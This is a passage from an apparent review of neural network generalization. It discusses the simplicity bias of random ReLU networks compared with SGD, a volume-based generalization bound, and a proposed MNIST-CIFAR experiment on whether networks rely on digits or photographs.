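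Teney and colleagues' explanation could reconcile part of this evidence. They argue that random networks that fit the data generalize because nearly all random ReLU networks compute simple functions. They reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss, but not with the network built from waves, which is not biased toward simple functions. This supports the claim that architecture is one source of the bias, but does not rule out the additional contribution from SGD that Peleg and Hein measured.

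Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a theoretical reason why random guessing can work. They study ReLU networks with width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network with width w and depth d can also explain the labels, the error on new data is at most about

w·d·W·D / n,

apart from constants and logarithms. Many different settings of the large network's weights compute nearly the same function as the small one, so together they take up a large volume. Doubling the large network's width roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this bound. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong.

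The volume argument suggests that random networks might also neglect harder features. On the MNIST-CIFAR images, recognizing the digit takes a much smaller network than recognizing the photograph, so solutions based on the digit could occupy far more of the weight space. The theorem does not prove this, because it bounds errors on new data of the same kind, where the digit and the photograph always give the same answer, and a network's error on such data does not show which one it uses.

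Guess and check could test where the preference for digits over photographs comes from. Researchers would sample random networks, keep those that fit about 16 MNIST-CIFAR images, and then shuffle the digits or the photographs in new images to see which the networks rely on. They would compare these networks with ones trained by SGD on the same images, because no method could learn much about photographs from so few examples. If the random networks relied on the digits as much as the SGD networks did, the architecture alone could account for the preference. If they relied on the digits less, gradient descent would be adding to it.
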